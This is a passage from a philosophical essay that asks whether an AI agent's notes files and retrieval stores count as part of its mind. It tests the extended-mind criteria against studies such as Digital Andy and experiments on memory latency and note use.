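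Record and Miller point out that we don't treat biological memory this way. Inga can doubt a hazy memory, and it is still her memory. Clark could have said that Otto can doubt a smudged page in the same way, but he gives trust priority over parity.

Their main example is a driver who uses the GPS on a smartphone, a device that Chalmers had offered as a real case of an extended mind. They use a study of drivers by Barry Brown and Eric Laurier to list ordinary problems. The phone may lack information about roadworks, announce a turn too late at motorway speed, or say "continue" when it is unclear whether the driver has to do anything. Skilled drivers look over the route before they leave, compare the instructions with road signs, and ignore the phone when they stop for fuel. Credulous drivers have followed it onto railway tracks and into the sea. By the trust condition, the phone is a better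 candidate for part of the credulous driver's mind than the skilled driver's.

For Record and Miller, a driver who compares the phone's directions with the road signs is actively checking it, which counts against trust. Glancing at the phone to make sure it is still on is only monitoring and doesn't. They also argue that how much a responsible person should check depends on what is at stake, so the same phone might be part of the driver's mind on a casual trip but not on a dangerous one.

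Record and Miller are right that unquestioning acceptance is a poor sign of good navigation, but it is less clear that this refutes the trust condition, which was meant to identify beliefs. Gullible people have beliefs too, and the driver on the railway tracks presumably believed that this was the road. The objection works better against applying the condition to processes. A driver who checks the phone's directions against the signs is still using the phone to work out where to go, perhaps more intelligently than one who simply obeys it.

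For the same reason, the 91% trust score in the invented log doesn't measure how well the agent worked. The eight notes that the agent read but did not act on may all have been out of date, in which case an agent that acted on all 88 would score higher and do worse work. Training the agent to compare old notes with current files would reduce its mistakes, but by Clark's standard it would also make the notes less a part of the agent.

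The philosopher Duncan Pritchard raises a related worry, that people have to take responsibility for stored information before it can count as their knowledge. Clark answers that the brain constantly estimates how reliable its sources are and weights them accordingly, without the person being aware of it. So a driver could be careful without ever stopping to inspect the phone. Record and Miller reply that responsible people sometimes have to explain what is wrong with a route, and unconscious weighting does not equip them to do that. Airline pilots go through a checklist aloud during take-off and landing so that the checks don't become automatic.

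One might also say that the skilled driver automatically trusts the combination of phone and road signs. Record and Miller wouldn't object to this, but they regard it as a dramatic reinterpretation of the condition. The difficulty is easy to see in software, where a scaffold could compare each note with the current files and pass on only those that agree. The model would then act on those notes without checking them itself. Whether the notes are trusted automatically depends on whether the subject is the model, which accepts every note it receives, or the model and scaffold together, which check every one. With a good enough filter, web search could pass the test too.

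Other epistemologists doubt that the conditions identify extended cognition at all. NDPR's 2018 review of *Extended Epistemology* describes Kenneth Aizawa's example of two students who both score 92 in an exam. Opie has studied, while Otis has learned nothing and secretly reads his answers from notecards. When the professor asks about the cards, Otis argues that they meet Clark's conditions and are no different from the calculators that all the students may use. She fails him anyway. Aizawa concludes that a cognitive capacity requires particular ways of handling representations whose meaning, unlike that of written words, does not come from convention.

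The story is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Otis takes the cards to only one exam, so they are not a constant in his life, and the professor may be punishing him for breaking the rules, whether or not the cards are part of his mind. The reviewer suggests that credit may work differently in education. But if Otis carried the cards everywhere for years, the first reply would no longer apply, and many people would still say that he hadn't learned the material.

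J. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup think the conditions should also require the subject to have reliable grounds for endorsing the resource that don't depend on the resource itself. It's unclear how Otto could meet this requirement, because he can't use the notebook to confirm its own reliability, and his biological memory is too poor to confirm it. A model that remembers earlier conversations only through its notes is in much the same position. It can check some notes against the programmer's files, but a note about what the programmer said last month may be the only evidence of what was said.

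### Degrees, upkeep and feedback

Heersmink describes how closely a person and a thing fit together, instead of looking for necessary and sufficient conditions. He uses eight dimensions, all matters of degree. Two are reliability and trust. A third is durability, which is how long the relationship lasts and how often it is repeated. He divides accessibility into two dimensions, ease of use and ease of understanding. Information flow may run one way, as from a road sign, or back and forth. Individualisation is how far the user has adapted the thing, as when a scholar underlines and annotates a book. Transformation is how far using the thing changes it or the user, as when someone learns a city from a map and no longer needs the map.

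An agent's notes would do well on most of these, since they last for months and are about one programmer. Transformation is an exception on the model's side, because reading the notes doesn't change its weights, though the notes themselves can change a good deal. Heersmink's idea of trust is also broader than Clark's, because it includes *explicit* trust, where someone evaluates information before accepting it. A driver who checks the route and then relies on it would therefore still count as trusting it to some degree.

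The eight dimensions give an engineer more information than a single verdict would, but Heersmink refuses to rank them, arguing that a ranking would lead people to overlook some. A candidate part that scores higher than another on all eight is more closely integrated, but if each scores higher on some, the framework gives no way to say which is more closely integrated overall. Heersmink accepts that in a large range of cases it may be unclear whether something is part of the cognitive system or only an aid to it. That seems true of many AI agents, but it means the framework can't settle disputes about them.

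Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, keeps the three conditions and adds a fourth, *maintainability*. Unlike Otto's notebook, an AI system can act on its own and change what its user wants. One of Oliveira's examples is a music recommender that shifts people's tastes although nobody programmed it to. A person who adopts such a system therefore has to keep evaluating it and expel it if it stops meeting the conditions. Oliveira also considers what would happen if the AI did the maintaining, and answers that designers must make it subordinate to the human before release and give it an off switch. He advises against forming such close partnerships with these systems at all until people understand them better.

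This is sensible advice about what to rely on, but it is an awkward test of what is already part of someone's mind. A person who constantly evaluates a source is not trusting it automatically, so maintainability conflicts with the trust condition. Reviewing the source occasionally, and relying on it as usual in between, would ease the conflict. A harder case is someone who depends so heavily on an assistant that they can no longer judge it or turn it off. By Oliveira's criterion, the assistant isn't part of that person's mind, though it may influence their thinking more than anything they could still expel. People can't expel unreliable parts of their brains either. When the model is the subject, software often maintains the notes, merging and deleting them without human review.

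Palermos (2013), in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, replaces trust with feedback as the criterion. He argues that a person and a thing form an extended cognitive system if and only if they continuously affect each other. Their contributions then depend on each other, so we can't separate them and add them up. Heersmink's example of writing an academic paper fits this well. The writer works out details from an outline, has to revise the outline because of them, and then works out more details from the new outline. Kirchhoff (2017), in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, also argues that in the right circumstances continuous mutual causation is a way of being part of a system.

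The feedback criterion deals with Rupert's operator example. Otto listens to the number and dials it, but he doesn't change the directory, and Palermos accepts that directory services and shopping lists may not qualify. But Record and Miller say that the criterion also appears to exclude Otto's notebook, and that Palermos is undecided about whether the criterion works for mental states as well as processes.

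Palermos's criterion could reverse the result that the other conditions suggest for Codex. The agent reads its note about the programmer's preference for plain-text diagrams once and then leaves it alone, perhaps for months. But it may write a diagram into the README, read the file back and correct the diagram many times in an afternoon. By Palermos's criterion, while the agent is drawing, the README has a better claim than the note to be part of it.

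## Deciding whether close coupling makes something a part

Suppose the note about plain-text diagrams does a job that we would call remembering if it happened inside the model, and the agent looks the note up when it matters, reads it easily and acts on it without checking. The note could still be just an aid that the agent uses very often. People rely on their glasses all day and trust what they see through them, but few would call the glasses part of their minds. So the third step is to decide whether the note is part of the agent's remembering or only affects it. Philosophers use the word *constitution* for being part of something, as opposed to causing it. Rupert's *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) takes the extended view to mean that cognitive states literally contain things in the environment, as wholes contain their proper parts.

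### The pencil and the mathematician

The philosophers Adams and Aizawa think defenders of the extended mind keep making the same mistake, which they call the *coupling-constitution fallacy*. Defenders describe how closely a thing is linked to a thinker, then conclude that it is part of the thinking. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke about this. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Clark's answer, they suggest, would be that it was coupled to the mathematician. The neurons that make a muscle contract, for example, are closely linked to it but are not part of it. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, they add the example of the metal strip in a thermostat. It bends with the temperature of the room and controls the air conditioner, but the bending doesn't spread into the room.

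If they are right, the score sheet for the agent's notes cannot show whether the notes are parts of the agent. Even if an engineer raised every score to 100%, that would show only that the agent uses its notes a great deal.

Adams and Aizawa want a mark of the cognitive that depends on what goes on inside the candidate. They propose that cognitive processes involve *non-derived content*, which means representations that don't get their meaning from convention. People can't decide by agreement what a group of neurons will mean, as they can with a yellow flag that means surrender. Adams and Aizawa also expect cognitive processes to follow causal laws of their own, such as the laws of memory that psychologists have found in people. They accept the parity principle because they interpret it as claiming only that location doesn't determine whether a process is cognitive. They allow that a person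 with synthetic light-sensitive cells in the eye might have a mind that extended beyond the organism, but they claim that the tools people use today don't extend the mind.

This mark is hard to apply. Kaplan (2012) objects in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition* that there is no accepted theory of non-derived content, and quotes Adams and Aizawa's admission that it is unclear which objects have it. Facchin argues in *Why can’t we say what cognition is* that current cognitive science doesn't allow us to identify any mark of the cognitive.

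The note in Codex's store is in English, so its meaning is conventional. It is less clear whether the same is true of the model's weights. They are a little like neurons, because training sets them without anyone agreeing in advance what each number will mean. But whether anything in the model has content of its own is as hard to settle as whether the model thinks. If nothing does, neither the model nor the note is cognitive by this mark, so there is no mind for the note to extend.

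### Clark's reply

In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, his reply to Adams and Aizawa, Clark retells their pencil joke about a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex, which thinks there is a spiral pattern because it is coupled to the monkey. His version is just as silly as theirs, since no single neuron thinks, but neurons are still parts of monkeys that do. So the pencil's inability to think doesn't show that it can't be part of a larger system that thinks. Clark says the conditions on Otto's notebook were always about when an object belongs to such a system, and that he and Chalmers never claimed that just any coupling would be enough.

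He also answers the point about conventional meaning by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of printed text that they can recall and read later. We would count the pictures as part of their memory, even though the words in them get their meaning by convention. Otto's notebook is similar because, when he reads it, it guides him through brain states that do have content of their own.

Clark's best point may be that coupling would still matter even if we had a mark of the cognitive. The mark might tell us what sort of thing can be part of a mind, but we would still have to find out whose mind a given thing was part of. For example, two agents may have identical notes files on the same server, and one file belongs to the first agent only because that agent's scaffold reads and writes it.

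Adams and Aizawa reply that a system can have parts that don't do what the system does. An air-conditioning system includes a thermostat, which doesn't cool the air. A sound system includes a volume control, but only the speakers make the sound. So Otto and his notebook could form a cognitive system in which all the cognition happens in Otto's brain.

This argument works better for processes than for beliefs. Showing that the note belongs to a system that reasons doesn't show that the agent's reasoning about the diagram takes place in the note. But nobody thinks that Inga's memory of the address does any reasoning while she is asleep. It counts as her belief because of how it is placed to guide her. Clark can say the same of the notebook, which could be part of the system without doing any reasoning, just as a volume control is part of a sound system without producing sound.

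Clark has therefore answered the joke, but he hasn't shown that Otto and the notebook make up one cognitive system, rather than a cognitive system with a very good aid. He thinks they do because the notebook guides Otto much as a belief would, and anyone the original story didn't convince has no new reason to accept this. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not the Fred Adams who writes with Aizawa) and Maher reach a similar position. They deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but think the accusation points to an important question about when cognition spreads across a tightly coupled system. Their answer is that the system as a whole has to take responsibility for its semantic activity, roughly for what it means, which would be a demanding test for a model and a text file.

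### Which explanation costs less

A defender of the embedded view can agree with every observation about how Otto uses his notebook. Krickel's *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion* describes this as the view that the brain does all the cognition, while the body and the environment supply its inputs and receive its outputs. In the case of Codex, a defender would say that the scaffold gave the model a note and the model worked out the diagram. The extended view predicts the same diagram, so we can't choose between the two views by watching what the agent draws.

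Rupert's *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems* (2010) uses general principles for selecting theories to decide between the embedded and extended views, an approach he calls the conservatism-or-simplicity argument. The embedded view has an obvious advantage by these principles because it claims only what everyone already accepts, that brains do cognitive work and that outside things affect them. Wheeler supports the extended view, but he agrees that cognition in the head is the default because research based on it has been so successful. He would give up that default only for data it can't account for, a better explanation or a convincing philosophical argument.

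The embedded view is the simpler theory, but Clark and Chalmers argue that the extended view makes everyday explanations shorter. If the notebook is outside Otto's mind, every explanation of what Otto does needs an extra step about the notebook, which Clark calls the "Otto 2-step".

Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, doubts that we need the notebook to explain Otto's walk. Otto walks to 53rd Street because reading the page made him consciously believe that the museum was there. Twin Otto, whose notebook says "51st", would walk the same way if he misread it as "53rd". We can therefore leave the notebook out of the explanation, as we leave out the sidewalk. But Inga's stored memory also affects her walk only through what comes to mind, so the same argument leaves it out too. Gertler accepts this, because she thinks that, strictly speaking, only conscious states are part of the mind, and Otto's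 standing beliefs are no more part of it than his notebook is. Her argument therefore doesn't help someone who wants to count Inga's memory as part of her mind but not Otto's notebook as part of his.

People often need the extra step when explaining what an AI agent did. If Codex draws an image file by mistake, the programmer may be satisfied with "it forgot what I like", but an engineer investigating the mistake has to find out whether the note was missing, the search failed to return it, or the model didn't use it. Needing that detail doesn't put the note outside the agent, since a neurologist would also want to know whether Inga had lost a memory or couldn't retrieve it. But shorter explanations are a weaker reason to count the note as part of the agent than to count Otto's notebook as part of him, because Otto's friends only want to know where he is going.

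### Demons and shared notebooks

Another problem with the extended view is that it might count far too much as part of the mind, which Wheeler and others call *cognitive bloat*. Sprevak's calendar program, which he had never run, was easy to exclude because it fails the four conditions on Otto's notebook, but Gertler designs a case to meet all of them.

Gertler imagines an evil demon that controls what Elsa consciously believes. The demon never sleeps, so it is always available. The beliefs appear in Elsa's mind, so she has easy access to them, and she can't help accepting them. She agreed to let the demon control her beliefs as it liked, because she wanted to be rid of some unpleasant ones and thought the demon was virtuous. Gertler argues that the four conditions make the demon part of Elsa's mind. Yet if Elsa reads Descartes and wonders whether a demon controls her thoughts, she is surely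 wondering about something outside herself.

The conditions may exclude the demon after all. They apply to information that is already available to the subject, as the address is in Otto's notebook before he looks. The demon makes up Elsa's beliefs on a whim, so until it acts there may be nothing that could count as her standing belief. Being unable to resist a belief also seems different from trusting its source. A demon that kept a fixed list of answers for Elsa would be harder to exclude.

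In Gertler's other case, Otto has a brother, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. They share a notebook, trust each other's entries completely and can't tell who wrote what. Under the reliability, accessibility and trust conditions, the notebook is part of both minds, so the brothers share a single belief rather than having two with the same content. Neither has access to it that the other lacks, though people are supposed to know their own minds in a way that others can't. Requiring past endorsement would limit each brother to the entries he had once accepted himself, and neither could say which those were. Clark and Chalmers accept that something like this could happen in an unusually interdependent couple. It would be far more common in software, where two agents can easily use the same notes file. Anyone who applies the conditions there has to accept overlapping agents or add a rule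 against them.

Clark says the conditions exclude most other people. But they limit only standing beliefs, so processes, such as working out a diagram, need a separate limit. Without one, we could count everything that affects a process for a few seconds as a part.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

Kaplan suggests borrowing a test from biology. Biologists regularly decide what belongs to a mechanism without a theory of cognition. They change the suspected part to see whether the overall performance changes, then change the performance to see whether the part changes. The philosopher Carl Craver calls this method *mutual manipulability*.

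One of Kaplan's examples is research on how monkeys sense vibration. In the 1960s, Vernon Mountcastle's group vibrated the skin of awake monkeys and found neurons in the cortex that fired in time with the vibration. Thirty years later, Ranulfo Romo and colleagues trained monkeys to judge which of two vibrations was faster, then replaced one of the vibrations with electrical stimulation of those neurons. The monkeys did the task as well as before. Researchers concluded that the neurons were part of the mechanism because changing the task changed the neurons' firing, and changing the firing could replace a touch on the skin.

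Write $\varphi$ for the state of the suspected part and $\psi$ for the performance of the whole. The test then has two halves:

$$\text{set } \varphi = \varphi_1 \;\Rightarrow\; \psi = f(\varphi_1), \qquad \text{set } \psi = \psi_1 \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi = g(\psi_1).$$

Either result may be a shift in probabilities, which is useful with models that sample their output. Each change must also be isolated, so an experimenter who changes the part must affect the performance only through that part.

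The second half of the test excludes background conditions, which affect a behavior but aren't changed by it. People reach for things differently when gravity is doubled or halved, but reaching doesn't change gravity. Similarly, a wall's surface affects how well a gecko grips it, but the gecko's climbing doesn't change the surface. But a bluefin tuna makes small whirlpools with its tail and then uses them to swim faster, so Kaplan counts the whirlpools as part of its swimming mechanism. He thinks Otto's notebook is like the whirlpools, because Otto goes to a different street if someone changes the address in it, and he rewrites the notebook if he has a lot to remember. Kaplan calls this result provisional because nobody has run the experiment.

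An engineer can run this test on an agent's notes file. For the first half, the engineer changes "plain text" to "image file" in one note, keeps the model, the request and every other note the same, and has the agent draw the diagram perhaps 50 times with each version. If the share of plain-text diagrams falls sharply, the note passes the first half. For the second half, the engineer gives the agent different work and checks whether the note changes. An agent that rewrites the note when the programmer complains about a diagram resembles Otto. If the agent only reads the note, its work never changes the wording, and the note looks more like the gecko's wall. The file may also record when the agent last read each note. That record changes with every job, but it fails the first half because altering it doesn't affect the diagram.

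Whether a note that the agent only reads passes the test depends on what we test. The extract from the store that appears in the agent's input changes with the work. A request for a diagram brings up the note about diagrams, and a request to fix a bug brings up something else. So the extract can pass while the stored note fails. Craver's parts are activities, such as a neuron's firing, which is a reason to test what the store supplies rather than what it contains. But the gecko's wall could then pass too, since climbing changes the forces on it.

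Kaplan is also inconsistent about what failing the test shows. He says that anything that passes is a component and that something that fails may still be one, but then he excludes gravity and the wall because they fail. By his stated rule, the test doesn't settle whether the note that is only read is a component.

### Too many parts

The test also admits things that few people would call parts. Krickel's example is tiredness and sleep. Being tired makes people sleep and sleeping makes them less tired, but neither is part of the other. She points out that Craver's original version also requires the part's activity to take place within the region of space and time that the whole performance occupies, a condition Kaplan leaves out. This region is fairly clear for a person copying a pattern, but much less clear for Codex, which runs partly on the programmer's computer and partly on a distant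 server.

The programmer's complaint about the missing bike shed changes the diagram, and a different diagram would have led to a different complaint. If the performance includes the whole afternoon's exchange, the programmer is part of the mechanism that drew the diagram. That conclusion is defensible, but it hardly makes the programmer part of Codex.

A usage limit can also pass this test. The agent's work raises the count, and setting the count to its maximum ends the work. Craver noticed the same problem with the heart. Stopping the heart would interfere with a word-completion experiment, and a gruelling enough experiment would change the heartbeat. In a proposal Krickel discusses, Hewitson, Kaplan and Sutton look at how specific the effects are. Interfering with the heart can ruin the performance but can't change its details. Similarly, the usage limit can stop Codex from drawing a diagram,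 but unlike the note, it can't determine what kind of diagram Codex draws.

Krickel replies that this test still counts arms and legs as parts of the mind. In an experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues, people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen. They kept glancing back at the pattern instead of memorising it, and took about three times as long when they had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. Kaplan concludes that the eye movements are part of the mechanism behind the task. But the arm movements pass the same test, because a different pattern makes people move their arms differently, and nudging an arm changes where a block ends up. Nobody thinks this shows that the mind extends into the arm. The command that Codex uses to write files passes the test in much the same way, and this doesn't show that the command is part of the agent either.

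Krickel's solution is to vary the task. Something is a *cognitive constituent* only if it passes and remains a component however researchers test the ability. People could say aloud where each block should go, so their arms wouldn't qualify. Their eye movements might not qualify either if people could do the task blindfolded by touch, which Krickel leaves open. She thinks hand gestures may qualify for spatial problems, because people gesture in many different versions of such tasks and do worse when they aren't allowed to.

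To apply Krickel's method to Codex, the engineer first has to name the ability, such as knowing what kind of diagram this programmer likes. The agent could show it by drawing a diagram, choosing between two finished ones or answering a direct question. It can answer a question without writing a file, so the file-writing command isn't part of the ability. If changing the note changes the result in every version of the task, the note is still a candidate. Krickel admits that no one can try every version, and that this is as much a problem for showing that brain regions are cognitive constituents as for showing that gestures are. Her method also starts from behaviour that everyone agrees is cognitive. People copying blocks from memory meet that condition, but many would deny that Codex does. For them, the note would be part of how the software gets the diagram right without being part of a mind.

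## Judging a model with a memory store

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book about AI agents, already compares agents' memory stores to notebooks and points out that a model may gain abilities once software and storage surround it. But an agent can have a store and not consult it, or consult it and ignore what it reads. To apply the three steps to a real store, we have to know what starts a lookup, what the lookup returns and what the model does with the result.

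### How Digital Andy answers a question

Smart and colleagues made Digital Andy from 58 of Clark's works: seven books, 34 journal articles and 17 contributions to edited volumes, or nearly 980,000 words. Another group had already imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett by training GPT-3 further on his writings, which changed its weights. Smart and colleagues instead put Clark's texts in an online database, without changing the model's weights.

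They cut the texts into passages in two ways, by paragraph (7,931 passages) and by section (1,086). An *embedding model* then turned each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The database holds the passages and their numbers.

Suppose a user types "Do you think AI systems could have extended minds?" The app sends the question to the embedding model and gets back another 1,536 numbers. The database compares these with the numbers for the stored passages and returns the closest ones, either 20 paragraphs or five sections depending on a setting. The app then writes a prompt containing the passages, the question and an instruction to use the passages in the answer. It also tells the model to impersonate Clark. The app calls the language model, a version of GPT-3.5 from late 2023, only after these steps, and then shows its answer to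 the user. Engineers call this method *retrieval-augmented generation*.

How the texts are split up affects what the model can retrieve. When a user asked about Clark's cat, Lolo, the model answered correctly if the texts were split into paragraphs, but if they were split into sections it didn't know that Clark had a cat, even though Lolo was in the database both times. The numbers that represent a whole section mostly reflect its general topic, so the search missed a cat mentioned in passing. Checking whether the fact was in the store would not reveal this failure of access.

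### When the model already knows

Smart and colleagues asked the model 20 questions with and without the passages. With ChatGPT's usual instructions and no passages, it said it was not familiar with "wideware", a term Clark uses, and answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. It got both right when given the passages, but also without them when the instructions told it to impersonate Clark. Training had evidently stored a good deal of Clark's philosophy in the weights, and the new instructions were enough to make the model use it.

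Smart and colleagues call this the *redundancy problem*. Otto needs his notebook because he can't remember the address, whereas Digital Andy's database partly repeats what the model could produce anyway. To see whether this matters, they imagine an Inga who remembers where the museum is but still looks it up in a notebook. If the notebook guides her walk just as Otto's guides his, it is hard to see why her unused memory should matter. Likewise, when someone multiplies 777 by 999 on paper, the paper helps them get the answer even if they might have managed it in their head.

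They allow one exception. If Inga reads the notebook but relies on her memory instead, her belief doesn't depend on the notebook. So redundancy is a problem only if the model ignores the passages.

Their evidence that it doesn't is suggestive. The model sometimes mentioned the retrieved information even though the prompt told it not to. With the passages, it also gave a better answer about the Dark Room Problem, which asks why we don't all sit in dark rooms if our brains try to minimise surprise. It connected the problem to that theory of the brain only when it had the passages. But Smart and colleagues judged the answers informally and collected only one per question in each condition. A better test would be to alter the passages, as with the note about diagrams.

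Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, ran tests of this kind on agents that save experience from earlier tasks, some as step-by-step records of successful attempts and the rest as short lessons. Performance usually fell sharply when the researchers swapped the records for irrelevant ones, but it usually changed very little when they swapped the lessons for irrelevant ones or for strings of symbols.

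One of the systems stored only lessons. Zhao and colleagues found that its agents did worse when they removed the lessons altogether, but hardly any worse when they kept the heading and replaced the lessons with meaningless characters. So a store can improve an agent's work even if the agent makes little use of its contents. Anyone who only compared performance with and without the store, as in the Digital Andy test, would have concluded that the agents relied on the lessons.

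Zhao and colleagues blame vague lessons, models' tendency to favour nearby text over retrieved text, and tasks that the model had already learned enough about in training. The note about plain-text diagrams may do better because it is specific and no model could have learned this programmer's tastes in training. Smart and colleagues similarly say that their own project had a redundancy problem because Clark is famous, and that it would not have had one with a philosopher's unpublished papers.

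Developers can also reduce the overlap between a model's weights and its memory store by changing the model. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to suppress recall from their weights and answer from retrieved evidence instead. They decline to answer more often when the evidence is insufficient. They are closer to Otto than GPT-3.5 was.

### What starts the search

The second problem for Digital Andy is that the language model never looks anything up. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum. In Digital Andy, the app searches before the model runs and gives it the passages. Smart and colleagues call this the *agency problem*.

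They consider a case where a man called George looks things up for Otto. If Otto asks him to, or if George watches Otto and anticipates what he will need, the information might still be part of Otto's extended mind. But the app isn't responding to the model in either way, and it could just as well be the subject as the model could. They conclude that Digital Andy doesn't qualify as an extended system.

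A footnote adds that the three authors don't all agree on how important the agency problem is, and that the paper's views are those of Smart, the lead author. Clark is one of the other two, but the footnote doesn't say who disagrees.

There is a good case for disagreeing. None of the four features of Otto's notebook requires him to start each lookup deliberately. Whether the agency problem arises also depends on what counts as the subject. Something outside the bare model does the searching, but the model as the app runs it does its own searching, much as Inga's brain retrieves an address before she is aware of wanting it. So the agency problem may only show that the bare model was the wrong choice of subject.

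Smart and colleagues think that newer designs avoid both problems by letting the model start the search. In *active* retrieval, the system checks the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its first attempt at an answer. Low probabilities suggest that the weights don't contain the needed information, and trigger a search. This deals with the agency problem because the model helps start the search, and with redundancy because it searches only when its internal memory is likely to fall short. Many current models directly control when to call a search tool.

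In practice the software still influences when the model consults its memory. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a directory of files that Claude can read and edit through tool calls. In one example, a user wants help with a customer service ticket. Claude lists the directory, finds one file of service guidelines and another on refunds, and opens the guidelines. But Anthropic's software automatically adds an instruction to the input telling Claude to view the directory before doing anything else. This doesn't seem to bring back the agency problem. If Otto's doctor had told him always to check his notebook first, Otto would still be the one checking. The instruction does mean, though, that a high consultation rate partly measures how well the model follows instructions.

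The answer to redundancy is weaker, because it requires the model to know what it doesn't know. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five commercial models on questions about two days of news that appeared after their training. Some of what looked like knowledge of their own limits was sensitivity to how the questions were worded. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that models often search when no search could improve the answer, especially reasoning models and in multi-turn conversations. Model-initiated searches can therefore still be redundant. If Smart and colleagues are right about the Inga who uses a notebook, this redundancy is harmless as long as the model uses what it finds.

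### A time limit for memory

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, propose a way to calculate how fast a store must be to count as "directly available". They focus on *working memory*, the information an agent keeps at hand while it works. They argue that a store can belong to it only if a lookup takes little time compared with a step of reasoning, meaning one call to the model. An agent can check a fast store at every step, but has to ration its lookups in a slow store, often to one at the start of each turn.

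Let $r$ be the time the model takes for one step, $c$ the time for one lookup, and $f$ the number of lookups per step. Memory then takes $fc$ out of a total of $r + fc$. If a designer allows memory at most a share $\beta$ of the total, we have

$$fc \le \beta(r + fc) \quad\Rightarrow\quad (1-\beta)\,fc \le \beta r \quad\Rightarrow\quad f_{\max} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{r}{c}.$$

Khan and Lipizzi set $\beta$ at 0.1 and $r$ at one second, so the first fraction is 1/9 and each step has about 111 milliseconds for memory. Each lookup involves embedding the query and searching the store. If both happen on the agent's own computer, a lookup takes 116.6 microseconds and the agent has time for 953 per step. If a remote service does the embedding, a lookup takes about 202 milliseconds and the agent has time for 0.55 per step, or roughly one every two steps. If the store is remote too, a lookup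 takes about 312 milliseconds and the agent has time for only 0.36 per step.

By their figures, the embedding matters more than the speed of the store, although they describe the store's speed as what separates a database the agent connects to from memory the agent has. A remote embedding service, which they call the remaining bottleneck, is enough to push an agent with a fast local store below one lookup per step. The result also depends on $\beta$, the share of time the designer lets memory take. At 24%, even the fully remote set-up allows a lookup at every step, though the order of the three set-ups doesn't change.

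The criterion also depends on how fast the thinker is. Khan and Lipizzi accept that a store that takes 110 milliseconds to return a result could be working memory for a slow enough agent. For people, with deliberate acts of about a second and access times of 50 to 200 milliseconds, they get between 0.6 and 2 lookups per step, which they think fits the limits of human working memory. Otto takes seconds to find a page in his notebook, so the notebook is not working memory by this criterion.

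This is compatible with the extended mind, because Khan and Lipizzi classify the notebook as extended long-term memory, which is all that Clark and Chalmers needed. Clark and Chalmers allowed that beliefs can be slow to retrieve. Codex needs the note about diagrams perhaps once per job, so a delay of a third of a second is no reason to deny that it remembers the programmer's tastes. The time limit matters more for processes in which the agent keeps going back to the store.

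### Repeated security alerts

To show that a memory store's speed affects more than waiting time, Khan and Lipizzi gave an agent 24 security alerts in four turns of six. Half were reworded copies of earlier alerts. The model had to decide whether to investigate each alert or skip it as a duplicate, but it could see only its last four exchanges, so it forgot older alerts. A program called the guard could check the store before each investigation and block any that the agent had already done. The guard had 100 milliseconds per turn for lookups. When there wasn't enough time left for another lookup, investigations went ahead unchecked.

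The experimenters varied only the delay they added to each lookup. The table gives averages over five sets of alerts, with repeats out of a possible 12.

| Added delay | Lookups that fit | Repeats, GPT-5-nano | Repeats, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8–9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

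This result follows largely from the fixed time limit. A lookup that takes 110 milliseconds can't fit into 100, so in the last row the guard never ran, and 7.2 is the number of repeats that get through without it. The store gave correct answers at every speed, and Khan and Lipizzi acknowledge that delay did harm only by preventing checks. Beyond what the timings imply, the experiment shows that the models recognised only about five of the 12 duplicates on their own, and that the guard made no mistakes when it ran.

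The limit is also much stricter than their formula, which allows 111 milliseconds per step, while the experiment allowed 100 per turn of six alerts. If each alert takes the model one step of about a second, the formula would allow roughly 667 milliseconds per turn, and six lookups at 110 milliseconds take 660. So the slowest store in the table could have checked almost every alert without breaking the 10% rule. Khan and Lipizzi also tried higher limits with GPT-5-nano. At 500 milliseconds per turn, the guard made about 15 lookups and repeats fell to 1.6. They say that raising the budget "does not buy the guard back", but the trend suggests that a little more time would have restored it.

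A simpler method did nearly as well as the fast guard. When the scaffold copied the store's contents into the input once at the start of each turn, the two models averaged 0.6 and 0.4 repeats, and the difference from the fast guard could easily be chance. This method can miss only duplicates that arise within a turn. For this task, then, a store can be slow as long as something reads it at the right moments. Speed therefore seems to be one influence on how often a designer can practically consult the store, rather than the boundary of the agent's memory.

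Khan and Lipizzi say that speed only makes a store eligible to be working memory, and that the software also has to consult it and act on the answer. The guard does this before every investigation, so they count its store as extended working memory. But the agency problem returns, because the guard is part of the scaffold and the model doesn't start the lookup. They also say that the store did not make the model smarter. The system as a whole stops repeating itself, and if that system is the subject, the store was already part of it and doesn't extend it.

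### Five facts about a trip

In their other main experiment, the model did use the store itself. A user planning a trip mentions five requirements early in the conversation, such as being vegetarian, and in the sixth turn asks the agent to list them. The model's input contains only the last four messages, so by then the requirements are gone. Khan and Lipizzi ran this five times with each of four models, from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.5. Without a store, all 20 runs scored 0 out of 5. So did another 20 in which the instructions warned the model that earlier messages would disappear. With tools for saving and recalling facts, each model averaged between 3.6 and 4.8.

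A different method beat the store. The experimenters gave some agents no tools and told them to end every reply with a list of all the requirements so far. These agents copied the list forward each time and scored 5 out of 5 in all 20 runs. Khan and Lipizzi, who used a store that Khan develops, argue for the store because copying gets expensive as conversations grow. Over 25 turns, copying cost between 1.23 and 1.58 times as much as having no memory at all, while an improved version of the store cost between 1.00 and 1.26 times as much. Cost is a good reason to build a store, but not to call only the store memory, because the copied list did the same job.

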